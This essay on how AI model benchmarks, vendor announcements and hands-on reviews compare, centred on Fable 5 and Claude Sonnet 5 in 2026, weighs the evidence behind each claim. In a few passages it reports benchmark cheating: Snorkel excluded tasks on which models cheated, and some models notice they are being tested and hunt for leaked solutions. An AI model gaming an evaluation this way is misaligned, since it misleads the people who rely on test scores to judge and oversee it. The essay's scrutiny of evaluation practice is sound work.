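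Product companies' benchmarks disagree most where the differences between models are small. FrontierCode, CursorBench and Every's benchmark all put Fable 5 well ahead of the other models available in June. CursorBench 3.1 put Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 behind it, within one point of each other at their best settings, with Opus 4.8 last. But Opus 4.8 scored more than twice as much as GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode's Diamond set, and almost 30 points above Opus 4.7 on Every's benchmark. Some of this disagreement is noise, but the companies also test different work. Someone choosing among those three models would do better to use the benchmark closest to their own work than to average the benchmarks.

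Some companies outside programming also have tests. Zapier, which sells software for automating office tasks, has AutomationBench. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 led on it but completed only 26.2% of the tasks.

### How makers use these results

When Anthropic announced Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one day after FrontierCode's release, it wrote that the model had the benchmark's highest score of any frontier model, even at medium effort. The Decoder reports scores of 29.3% for Fable 5 and 13.4% for Opus 4.8. The second figure is Opus's score on Diamond, the hardest set, so the comparison evidently used that set. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 led Opus by 80.3% to 69.2%, a clear improvement, but one that sounds much less dramatic than more than doubling the score.

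The same announcement includes results from several companies with early access. Stripe, which processes payments, reported that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team over two months. The two months must be an estimate, since Stripe presumably didn't do the whole job twice. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on a finance benchmark from Hebbia, without saying by how much, and that it had "aced" nearly all of the trading firm IMC's evaluations. Anthropic described the customer comments that followed as a selection.

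These results are better evidence than a test Anthropic designed itself, because Anthropic didn't write the tasks or decide what counted as a good answer. But it did choose which companies to quote, so their praise is weaker evidence, like that of any hand-picked reviewers. Journalists can make the evidence sound more independent than it is. Franzen, covering Fable 5.2, wrote of high scores on "third-party benchmarks." Third parties did write the tests, but readers could easily assume that they also ran them and chose which scores to announce.

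A public leaderboard lets readers look up results that a maker didn't quote. On CursorBench 4.0, Fable 5.1 at Max scored 51.8% and cost $17.28 a task. Gemini 4 Argon scored 52.9% for $4.57, and Anthropic's own Sonnet 5.5 scored 55.5% for $7.05. The maker of Fable 5.1 would have little reason to advertise these results, but Cursor published them. The announcement itself gives readers no comparable way to check the remarks about IMC and Hebbia.

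Leaderboards can also support a maker's claim. On CursorBench 3.1, Fable 5 at medium effort scored 69.8%, five points above any other model's best result, so its strong results at medium effort weren't limited to FrontierCode. Epoch AI lists results from both benchmarks, but it takes them from Cursor and Cognition, so its listings aren't an additional check.

Makers also publish longer endorsements. Anthropic's customer story calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model, but Cursor also offers a model of its own. The story is most persuasive when it describes Schmidt's doubts. Fable 5 did so well on vague requests that his team suspected it of cheating and read its reasoning on the hardest tasks before accepting the score. This check gives readers a reason to believe the result beyond Schmidt's enthusiasm, but they have only his account, published by Anthropic,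 of what the team found.

In a July story about Cognition in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's senior vice president of research, says Fable 5 is the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. Alberti also co-wrote FrontierCode. Fable 5's FrontierCode score in the launch announcement and his praise in the customer story therefore both depend on Cognition's judgment, though a buyer who sees them may take them for two separate outside opinions.

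## What did outside reviewers add in the case of Claude Sonnet 5?

Anthropic had plenty of outside praise to quote when it launched Fable 5, but its next model, Claude Sonnet 5, got a cooler reception. It came out three weeks later, on June 30, 2026. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range model, cheaper than Opus and more capable than Haiku. Anthropic called Sonnet 5 the most agentic Sonnet yet and a substantial improvement on Sonnet 4.6, and claimed it performed close to Opus 4.8 at a lower price. Sonnet 5 cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and Anthropic planned to raise this to $3 and $15 on September 1. Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25.

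Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026) reports enough scores to check these claims. The last column below gives Sonnet 5's gain over Sonnet 4.6 as a share of Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real programs) | 58.1% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 46% |
| Toolathlon (office and web jobs with many tools) | 49.4% | 54.3% | 59.9% | 47% |
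| USAMO 2026 (olympiad proofs) | 55.0% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 59% |
| ChartMuseum (reading charts, without tools) | 59.3% | 70.1% | 75.8% | 65% |
| CursorBench (requests to a coding tool) | 49% | 61.2% | 63.8% | 82% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, as a rating) | 1395 | 1618 | 1615 | 101% |

The SWE-Bench Pro score for Opus is the one The Decoder published in June. Cursor and Artificial Analysis ran the last two tests themselves.

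Sonnet 5 beat Sonnet 4.6 on all six tests, so "substantial" seems fair, although it completed only 8.9% of the tasks on a benchmark of legal work, up from 8.0%. It matches Opus on professional documents but is 17 points behind on olympiad proofs. Anthropic concedes in the system card that the model trails its Opus and Mythos models in almost all cases. It also reports complaints from early users, including preachy refusals, occasional hallucinations and too much hedging on factual questions.

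Buyers had to read two documents to get the comparisons they needed. The announcement's table compares Sonnet 5 with two other Claude models but no rivals. The system card's summary table includes GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash but leaves out Opus 4.8. In *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the omission odd, since he had criticized other companies for leaving Opus out of their charts. He added the missing scores.

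### A price that never took effect

The most widely repeated outside finding was that Sonnet 5 cost more to use than Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis had worked with Anthropic to test the model before its release. Its *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) gives the model a score of 53 on the Intelligence Index, six points above Sonnet 4.6 and three below Opus 4.8, and reports an average cost of $2.29 a task. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* puts the average at $1.97 for Opus 4.8 and about $1.20 for Sonnet 4.6.

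Sonnet 5 was cheaper per token than Opus but used far more tokens, which a buyer who compared only the price lists would have missed. At Max effort it wrote about 40% more per task than Sonnet 4.6, and on two tests of office work it took about three times as many turns (a turn is one round of thinking and using a tool).

However, Artificial Analysis said at the time that it had calculated the $2.29 using the planned price of $3 and $15. On August 10, Anthropic cancelled the increase and made $2 and $10 permanent. At two-thirds of the planned price, the same work costs about $1.53, or 22% less than with Opus 4.8. Customers therefore never paid the price at which Sonnet 5 was more expensive than Opus on this index. Sonnet 5 still cost about 27% more per task than Sonnet 4.6, so The Decoder's complaint about a hidden price rise still holds, although the rise is smaller.

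The change to a lower price undermines several of the reviewers' verdicts. They could hardly have foreseen it, since Anthropic had announced the higher price and used it for cost charts in its own system card. Mike Taylor of Every had considered Sonnet 5 for an audience simulation tool he built, but held back partly because Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and Gemini, his default there, cost $2. Mowshowitz wrote that he would need a bigger discount before he used Sonnet instead of Opus for most purposes. The discount increased five weeks later.

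### Three hours on a broken build

Every published its review on July 2, under a headline saying that the model impressed no one. Parrott judged Anthropic's claim of "most agentic" mostly true, because the model makes more decisions than older Sonnets, though not always better ones. She called the claim about Opus shaky, since Sonnet 5 seemed to need high effort settings to get near Opus, and at those settings its price advantage began to disappear. She thought "substantial" overstated the improvement over Sonnet 4.6. The staff also found that the model hallucinated and misread sources, but that Anthropic's claims about less flattery and more reliable refusals held up better.

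The most damaging evidence came from Kieran Klaassen, who ran Every's LFGBench coding tasks. He watched Sonnet 5 work for three hours on a program that wouldn't build, using up tokens without making progress. Austin Tedesco, who runs growth at Every, gave Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 the same request for a follow-up email. Opus asked some questions and then wrote a draft he could almost send, while Sonnet asked none and wrote one he would have had to rewrite line by line.

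CodeRabbit, which sells AI software for reviewing code, saw the same persistence and liked it. In *Claude Sonnet 5 review*, Flores and Vijay (2026) describe asking the model to write a program, run simulations with it and keep tuning the result. When they returned from lunch, it was still working without help. It built the whole application, and they concluded that this kind of diligence had previously required a more expensive model.

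Neither account is a controlled test, and Flores and Vijay don't compare the finished application with one from another model. The two accounts are compatible, though, because a simulation returns a result after each change, which shows whether the model is making progress, while a program that won't build may give the same error for hours. Long runs also seem to be normal for Sonnet 5. On AA-Briefcase, the test of office work, it averaged 183 turns, compared with 55 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published that figure, but only an outsider described a run in which most of the turns were wasted.

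Every's subtitle says that every use case for Sonnet 5 has a cheaper, faster or smarter alternative. This is a milder criticism than it sounds, because something cheaper and something smarter than a mid-priced model will nearly always exist. An alternative rules Sonnet 5 out only if it is better in one respect and no worse in any other that the buyer cares about. Jack Cheng, an editor at Every, at first enjoyed using Sonnet 5 to polish interfaces, work for which he found Opus, a smarter model, too slow.

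Many of the users Mowshowitz quotes also praised the model's speed. He gathered reactions for one day after the release, and they split sharply. Some people liked iterating quickly without losing their concentration, while others reported failed plans and sloppy answers. One found it much cheaper than Opus for real coding, and another found it often more expensive. These people weren't chosen to be representative, so their reactions can't show how common each experience was. But they suggest that Every's five testers missed a group of satisfied users, mostly people with easier tasks who wanted quick replies.

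Flores and Vijay found Sonnet 5 slower than Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't contradict those users, most of whom were comparing it with Opus. Speed also depends on the effort setting. One of Mowshowitz's respondents reported that at Max, Sonnet 5 took more than twice as long to think as Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz himself concluded that Sonnet 5 was a good choice for simple work but a poor main model for most people.

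### Fewer false alarms, more missed bugs

CodeRabbit also tested the models on a fixed set of code changes with known bugs. Precision, the share of a model's comments that pointed to real bugs, rose from about 29% with Sonnet 4.6 to between 38% and 40% with Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 caught only 50% to 51% of the bugs, compared with about 63% for Sonnet 4.6 and 57% for the setup CodeRabbit was using for its customers.

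If the set contained 100 bugs and each correct comment matched one of them, Sonnet 4.6 would find 63 bugs and raise about 154 false alarms, while Sonnet 5 would find about 50 and raise about 80. Switching to Sonnet 5 would spare programmers about 75 false alarms but let 12 or 13 more bugs through. A team that has started ignoring its review software might accept that trade, but a bank probably shouldn't.

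This may be the most useful result in any of the reviews, because Sonnet 5 did worse than the model it replaced and nothing in Anthropic's announcement suggested it would. A company that used Sonnet 4.6 to review code and upgraded because of the launch scores would have caught fewer bugs.

CodeRabbit nevertheless told most teams to switch. It praises how the model writes code, but it offers impressions, such as the model's habit of writing tests before the feature, rather than scores. Flores and Vijay also call Sonnet 5 a quieter reviewer, although in high-effort runs it posted almost 80% more nitpicks than Sonnet 4.6. Their one piece of advice to buyers that is backed by measurement concerns the top effort setting, which roughly doubled the cost of a review and found hardly any more bugs.

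### Claire Vo's blind scores

Claire Vo hosts the podcast *How I AI*, whose website promotes ChatPRD, a tool for writing product plans. On release day she published *Building a Custom Benchmark for Sonnet 5* (Vo, 2026), which compares five models on product plans, app prototypes, wireframes, coding and the tone of their replies to messages. Every model got the same prompts, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 graded the results against rubrics. Vo separately scored about 64 of the outputs from one to five without knowing which model had produced them, mainly by asking whether she would ship them.

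Under the model judges, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Pro tied for first place. Vo's own favorite was Sonnet 4.6, for its prototypes and its personality, and she put Gemini last. She then combined the two sets of scores, giving her own a weight of 70%:

| Place | Combined ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| 2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 3 | GPT-5.5 |
| 4 | Sonnet 5 |
| 5 | Opus 4.8 |

These rankings are inconsistent, because if the model judges gave Gemini and Sonnet 5 the same score and Vo scored Gemini lower, no weighting of the two overall scores can put Gemini ahead. Vo may have combined the scores task by task, with some tasks graded only by the models, or the leaderboard may contain an error. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, built the benchmark and the leaderboard, and Vo first saw the results while recording her show. She published the places but not the scores behind them, so Sonnet 5's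 fourth place is unreliable.

Her preference for Sonnet 4.6 is more believable because she formed it blind. She is one judge with strong tastes, and she admits that the model graders caught broken features she had missed. But Anthropic's own findings support her preference. Its early users described Sonnet 5 as cooler and more reserved than Sonnet 4.6 in personal conversations, and its audit of the model's character found no improvement in warmth or creative mastery. Someone who mainly wanted a pleasant assistant had little reason to upgrade, and could not have learned this from the coding scores.

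### Did Sonnet 5 beat GPT-5.5?

Several of Every's testers preferred GPT-5.5 to Sonnet 5. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark released the same week, initially ranked Sonnet 5 above GPT-5.5. Snorkel AI (2026), which sells data and testing environments to AI developers, built the benchmark with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) has 100 tasks, half of them private, based on recent changes to 12 open-source programs. The model gets a vague request, like one an engineer might receive in a chat message, and up to six hours to carry it out. To allow for solutions nobody foresaw, an AI agent grades new features by reading the finished code and writing tests to suit it, following a human expert's instructions. Other AI judges compare the code with the expert's solution and with the style of the surrounding program. A solution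 that passes the tests counts as a basic solve, and one that also satisfies the judges counts as a "tasteful" solve.

Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported tasteful solve rates on July 7 of 17.4% for Sonnet 5 and 15.9% for GPT-5.5. Ehrenberg, who leads the benchmark, had excluded 12 tasks on which some model had cheated, so these rates amount to about 15 tasks for Sonnet 5 and 14 for GPT-5.5, a difference of one task. GPT-5.5 had a much higher basic solve rate, 56.8% to Sonnet 5's 39.5%, or roughly 50 tasks to 34.

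The order reversed after Snorkel revised the benchmark at the end of July. According to *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026), it now runs each model three times, uses a panel of two judges instead of one, and excludes only five tasks. The current leaderboard, on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* page, has GPT-5.5 ahead on both measures:

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasteful solves, July 7 | 17.4% | 15.9% |
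| Basic solves, July 7 | 39.5% | 56.8% |
| Tasteful solves, current | 28% | 29.5% |
| Basic solves, current | 50.5% | 52.6% |

The new lead is also only about two tasks. The near doubling of GPT-5.5's tasteful rate is harder to explain, because Ehrenberg reports that the new panel is slightly stricter than the old judge, and the revised set has only seven more tasks. Whatever the cause, if one model's score can move by 14 points between versions, the benchmark can't rank two models that are 1.5 points apart.

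Snorkel's account of Sonnet 5 is also inconsistent about test awareness. Some models notice that they are being tested and look for a leaked solution. Ehrenberg's July 7 post reports signs of this awareness in three of Sonnet 5's 50 trials (6%), compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8. But in a talk Snorkel published nine days later, Ehrenberg described Sonnet 5 as the first model they had tested with substantially higher awareness. The two statements can't both be right unless they refer to different runs.

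### Tasks, effort, harness or taste?

Taste explains why Sonnet 5 came out ahead on the first leaderboard. GPT-5.5 produced far more working code, but only 28% of that code also passed the quality checks, compared with 44% of Sonnet 5's. Taste here means a single AI judge's opinion of whether code is tidy and fits its surroundings. It has little to do with the taste of Every's staff, who judged emails, edits and slides, or with Vo's liking for a model's personality.

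The harness probably mattered less. Snorkel runs every model in the same simple harness, while people at work use the makers' own apps. When Snorkel tried Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, both did somewhat better, but not enough for Ehrenberg to report the results separately. No such comparison exists for Sonnet 5.

The effort settings on the current leaderboard favor Sonnet 5, which runs at Max while GPT-5.5 runs at Extra-high. Sonnet averages 318 steps per task, and GPT-5.5 averages 85. The benchmark doesn't penalize slow work within its six-hour limit, but Klaassen had to wait for Sonnet to finish. A model that needs four times as many steps to reach the same answer can tie on the leaderboard and still be worse to work with.

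The tasks also overlap less than you would expect from the headlines. Snorkel tests only programming, and Klaassen was the only one of Every's five testers who based his verdict mainly on difficult coding tasks. He complained that Sonnet 5 had no advantage over Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, and both rank above it on every version of Snorkel's leaderboard that lists all three. So apart from the one-task lead over GPT-5.5, Snorkel and Every hardly disagree about which models are better.

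They differ more on how far behind Sonnet 5 is. Its tasteful solve rate of 28% is close to Opus 4.8's 30.5%, and its basic solve rate is higher, at 50.5% to 44.2%. Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 5 performs close to Opus therefore has more support from this test than from Every's.

### Beyond the announcement

Anthropic's system card already had some of the information missing from its announcement, so outside reviewers added less than someone who read only the announcement might think. The system card compares Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, for instance, but takes many of the rivals' scores from their makers or from public leaderboards. Artificial Analysis, Vo and Snorkel ran the competing models through the same tests themselves, which makes their comparisons fairer even where the results are noisy.

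Anthropic also published charts of cost against performance. These charts and Artificial Analysis's $2.29 figure both give the cost per attempt at a task, including failed attempts. A buyer would rather know the cost per task done properly. The table gives a rough estimate of this from Snorkel's data, dividing each model's average spending on output tokens by its tasteful solve rate.

| Model and effort | Tasteful solve rate | Output cost per attempt | Output cost per tasteful solve |
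|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Extra-high | 29.5% | $0.53 | $1.80 |
| Sonnet 5, Max | 28% | $1.81 | $6.45 |
| Fable 5, High | 34.7% | $2.98 | $8.59 |
| Opus 4.8, Max | 30.5% | $3.43 | $11.25 |

Sonnet 5's cost is its average of 180,700 tokens multiplied by the permanent price, and the other costs are Ehrenberg's figures. His figure for GPT-5.5 works out to about $15 per million tokens, half the $30 list price in Anthropic's system card. At the list price, GPT-5.5 would still cost only about $3.70 per solve. The estimate leaves out the cost of reading input, which probably makes Sonnet 5 look less expensive relative to Opus, since it takes more than twice as many steps.

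On these numbers, Anthropic was right that Sonnet 5 came close to Opus for less money, and Every was right that a buyer had a better alternative. GPT-5.5 solved slightly more tasks at well under a third of the cost, or a little over half if the higher token price applied. But the cost comparison with Opus depends on which results are used. Snorkel AI's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which uses results from before the revision, gives averages of 445,500 tokens a task for Sonnet 5 and 115,200 for Opus 4.8. With that usage, Sonnet's output would have cost about $4.46 per attempt and Opus's $2.88.

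Some of the outside coverage added no new measurements. Most of the scores in Mowshowitz's post come from the system card, and The Decoder's article relays Artificial Analysis's results. Anthropic's card also reprints Artificial Analysis's results on office work, so none of these is a separate confirmation. Mowshowitz did add something useful by reading the system card, which runs well over 140 pages, and picking out details that few customers would find, such as Anthropic's remark that it had flagged the second half of the model's training run as unhealthy. He thought this might explain some of the model's odd behavior.

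Every advised customers to buy something else, which a maker is unlikely to do. The advice suited the week when subscribers could still use Fable 5 within their plans. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 in June because of a US export-control order, and it returned on July 1, the day after Sonnet 5 came out, but plans would include it for only one more week. With Fable back, Cheng wondered when he would use Sonnet 5 at all, and said it might be the following week, when Fable left his plan.

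## How do hands-on reviews compare with formal evaluation?

The reviewers of Sonnet 5 often disagreed because they tried different tasks and wanted different things from the model. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) treats such disagreement as the purpose of hands-on reviews, not a defect.

One survey covered 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them AI experts or other technical people. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% of those who answered the question had met a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. A single mismatch was enough for a yes, and most of these people use AI every day, so the 86% figure is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it sounds. Asked how closely their impressions match published scores, half chose 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

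The survey also suggests that people test rather loosely. About three-quarters try tasks from their own work and two-thirds compare answers from different models, but only 39% rerun the same prompt and 10% keep a consistent set of tests. Nearly a third said benchmarks don't measure how stable a model is, which takes more than one answer to judge.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, chosen for variety, so they illustrate how people test but can't show how common each habit is. From the two sources, the researchers defined vibe-testing as adapting both the task and the standard for judging the answer to oneself. Someone might ask for a technical idea to be explained in terms of cooking, then judge the answer by whether a friend with no technical background could follow it. The researchers list seven ways the tasks vary, such as how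 much a request leaves unsaid, and 11 things people look for in the answers, such as how tiring they are to read. A benchmark uses the same tasks and standard for everyone, so two careful testers can disagree with it, and with each other, without anyone having made a mistake.

### Rewriting the question for a beginner

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether this changes which model wins. They took 100 short Python exercises and described four imaginary users, and GPT-5.1 rewrote each exercise as each user might have asked it. For comparison, a program produced neutral rewordings with no information about the user. Two models answered every version. AI judges compared each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and picked the one that suited the user better. If only one answer passed the exercise's tests, it won automatically.

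The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI also makes.

| Imaginary user | Original exercise | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B each solved about 94% of the original exercises, so they would have scored practically the same on a benchmark. But GPT-5.1 usually gives a brief solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor, and the judges, who were choosing for a beginner, preferred that. When the prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 gave them too, and the judges usually preferred its answers.

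But few beginners write prompts like these. One original exercise is 18 words long, while its beginner version is about 180 words and asks for a recap, a layout for a particular kind of notebook and some small experiments. When the researchers added only one to three words, such as "simple," to each exercise, GPT-5.1's win rate rose to just 16%. A real beginner who types a short question might still be better off with the smaller model.

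The judging is a more serious weakness. Six graduate students compared a sample of the answers in the same way as the AI judges. On the original exercises, they agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the AI judges about 89% of the time. On the rewritten exercises, these figures fell to 40% and 50%, no better than chance. Itzhak and colleagues call this inconclusive, since the sample had only eight rewritten exercises and the students found the long answers exhausting. That is fair, but it means no human has confirmed the AI judgments behind the study's most striking result.

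The size of the effect also depends on the setup. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote the prompts, answered them and helped judge the answers. When Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was not a judge, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner was 40%. That is ten times its rate on the original exercises, but it still lost overall. The researchers think the change of judges explains the drop. But GPT-5.1 had a 72% win rate on its own prompts even when the only judge was a model outside the contest, so the choice of prompt writer may matter too.

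The win rate for the beginner rose in every variation the researchers tried. This is decent evidence that a user's wording and standards can determine which of two models comes out ahead when their test scores are too close to tell them apart. It is weak evidence about how often this happens to real people, because the users were imaginary and each conversation was a single question and answer.

### What ten tasks can tell

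Suppose a reviewer gives two models the same ten tasks and prefers model A's work on seven of them. Statisticians usually express the uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. For seven wins in ten, one standard method puts model A's true win rate between about 40% and 89%, so it might be far better than the other model or slightly worse. If the two were equally good, one or the other would still win at least seven of the ten tasks about a third of the time.

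Small differences take far more tasks to detect. If the reviewer would really prefer A on 60% of tasks, the number of pairs needed is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and the 0.1 is the distance between a 60% win rate and an even split. Detecting a true win rate of 70% takes about 47 pairs, and detecting one of 80% takes about 20. Ties don't show which model is better, so if half the tasks end in a tie, the reviewer needs twice as many pairs.

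A hands-on review can help buyers even if it uses few tasks. A buyer who would prefer the new model only six times in ten has little reason to switch, and a reviewer with 20 good tasks will usually notice differences large enough to justify switching. The small sample is most of a problem when a reviewer declares a winner between two close models after an afternoon of testing.

Hands-on reviewers can easily miss rare faults. If a model spoils one job in 20, a reviewer who tries ten jobs has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need to try 59 for a 95% chance of catching the fault. But a single bad result is enough to show that a fault exists, though not how often it occurs. For example, Sonnet 5 spent three hours on a broken build at Every, which proved that the model can get stuck like that.

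### Knowing which model it is

More tasks reduce chance error, but they don't correct a reviewer's bias, and most hands-on reviewers know which model they are using.

Someone who has read that a new model is a breakthrough will look for signs of it. If the model fails, they may blame their prompt, whereas they might blame the model for the same failure if it had a poor reputation. Low expectations can also help a model, as they did when Shipper rated Fable 5.1.

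People tend to overrate a model at first because it is new. A turn of phrase that seems fresh in the first week can be unbearable by the sixth, long after the reviews have appeared. Habit has the opposite effect. People learn how to phrase requests for the model they use every day, and often write standing instructions to correct its faults. When they use the same phrasing and instructions with a new model, it may look worse than it would to somebody without those habits.

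Bias from a model's likeable manner is probably the hardest to notice, because for some buyers the manner is part of the product. A reviewer may overrate a model's reasoning because they enjoy talking to it, or underrate it because they don't. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the programmer Sean Goedecke admits that he would struggle to think of any model with GPT-4o's conversational style as very smart, though such a model could in principle be smart.

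These biases don't all favor the new model, so readers can't correct for them just by discounting a reviewer's enthusiasm. Hiding the model's name, as Vo did when she scored outputs for her own benchmark, removes most of the problem, but One Useful Thing points out that frequent users come to recognize models by their style. The name is also hard to hide during a week of ordinary work in an app that displays it.

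### Feeling faster

Reviewers often report that a model sped up their work. In early 2025, METR tested how reliable such impressions are. It recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks on which AI was allowed took 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. According to Dubach (2026), the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Experts had also predicted time savings, of 38% to 39%, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

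The slowdown applies to the tools of that period. METR started a second trial in August 2025, and METR (2026) reported in February that ten of the original programmers now took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while 47 new participants took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. A participant in the first trial had done the same, according to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, so the original slowdown may also have been somewhat overstated.

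METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Someone can honestly report a huge gain in speed on a dashboard that had little value and that they wouldn't otherwise have built. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

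No one knows whether people misjudge today's tools as badly as they misjudged those of 2025. METR knew of only one study that had compared the same people's perceived and measured gains, the 2025 trial. But the programmers in that trial were comparing AI with no AI. A reviewer who says one model feels quicker than another is probably judging a smaller difference, and would do better to time the work.

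### Inside an index

At the formal end, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains how the firm calculates its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, gives a quarter of the total to each of four categories:

| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| | AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | 657 | 1 |
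| | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 | 5 |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts and made-up answers) | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

The total score is a weighted average, so it can differ widely from the scores for individual areas. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Its average of 26.0 is twice its science score and well below its knowledge work score. For someone who wants help with office documents, the knowledge work score is more relevant than the average.

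Most of these scores are percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces a rating like a chess player's. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from that rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a lead of 100 rating points adds five points on that test and 0.75 points to the index. The firm runs every model under the same conditions, with some adjustments for what each model can handle. For AA-Briefcase, it draws judges from panels of three models, each from a different maker, to limit favoritism. On four other tests, which together make up 45% of the index, an OpenAI model does all the model-based judging. There is little room for favoritism when the judge only checks an answer against a key, but more when it applies a rubric.

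As with FrontierCode, repeated runs don't remove the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of up to six points, or 0.9 points on the index. A model that scored about 50% on every test would have a combined standard error of up to 1.5 index points, excluding AA-Briefcase, whose ratings don't fit this calculation. The error in the difference between two models is similar if the same tasks tend to be hard for both. By this rough estimate, Fable 5.2's lead of 65 to 62 over GPT-6.2 Astra is probably more than luck, but a lead of one point would mean very little.

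Readers can also misread the error bars that testers publish. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and draws a range of one standard error on either side of the average. Such a range contains the true value only about two times in three, so a reader who assumes the true value must fall inside it will be too confident.

Artificial Analysis has used nine versions of its index since January 2026, four of them introduced in September. It had good reason to change the index, because old tests get too easy. For the physics test, it discarded 30 of 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. But Sonnet 5's score of 53 in July came from a different mix of tests, so it isn't comparable with a score from November. Old index scores are therefore of limited use for comparing models over time, and reviewers' memories of older models are also unreliable.

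### Passing the tests and passing review

A benchmark can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. METR (2026) investigated this for SWE-bench Verified, which relies on automated tests. In the study, reported in March, four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

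The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. This suggests that maintainers disagree with one another or change their minds over time. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate counted as reaching half the human level. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests.

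Some of these changes failed to fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did substantially worse in these respects than Anthropic's models, and a buyer could not have learned this from its test score. According to OpenAI, these benchmarks have problems partly because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees.

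METR cautions that human programmers normally get comments and try again, whereas the models had one attempt, so better instructions or a round of feedback might have made many of the rejected changes acceptable. The newest model tested dates from September 2025. The maintainers also approved only 68% of the human work, all of which their projects had already accepted, so one maintainer's opinion of one change is weak evidence, and so is one reviewer's opinion of one email.

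FrontierCode is an attempt to build this kind of judgment into a repeatable test.

### Side by side

| | Hands-on review | Formal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the buyer's work | High if the reviewer does similar work, otherwise low | Depends on the tasks, and seldom covers style or a long exchange with the user |
| Repeatability | Low, since tasks, prompts and standards change | High if the tester publishes the settings and harness |
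| Sample size | A few people and usually a few dozen tasks at most | Dozens to thousands of tasks, often with several runs |
| Speed | Minutes to a week | Hours or days once the test exists, but months to create a good one |
| Cost | Mostly the reviewer's time | High to create, and long tasks are also expensive to run |
| Openness to checking | Readers can follow the reasoning but rarely see all the outputs | Outsiders can check public tasks, but models may have trained on them. Private tasks require trust |

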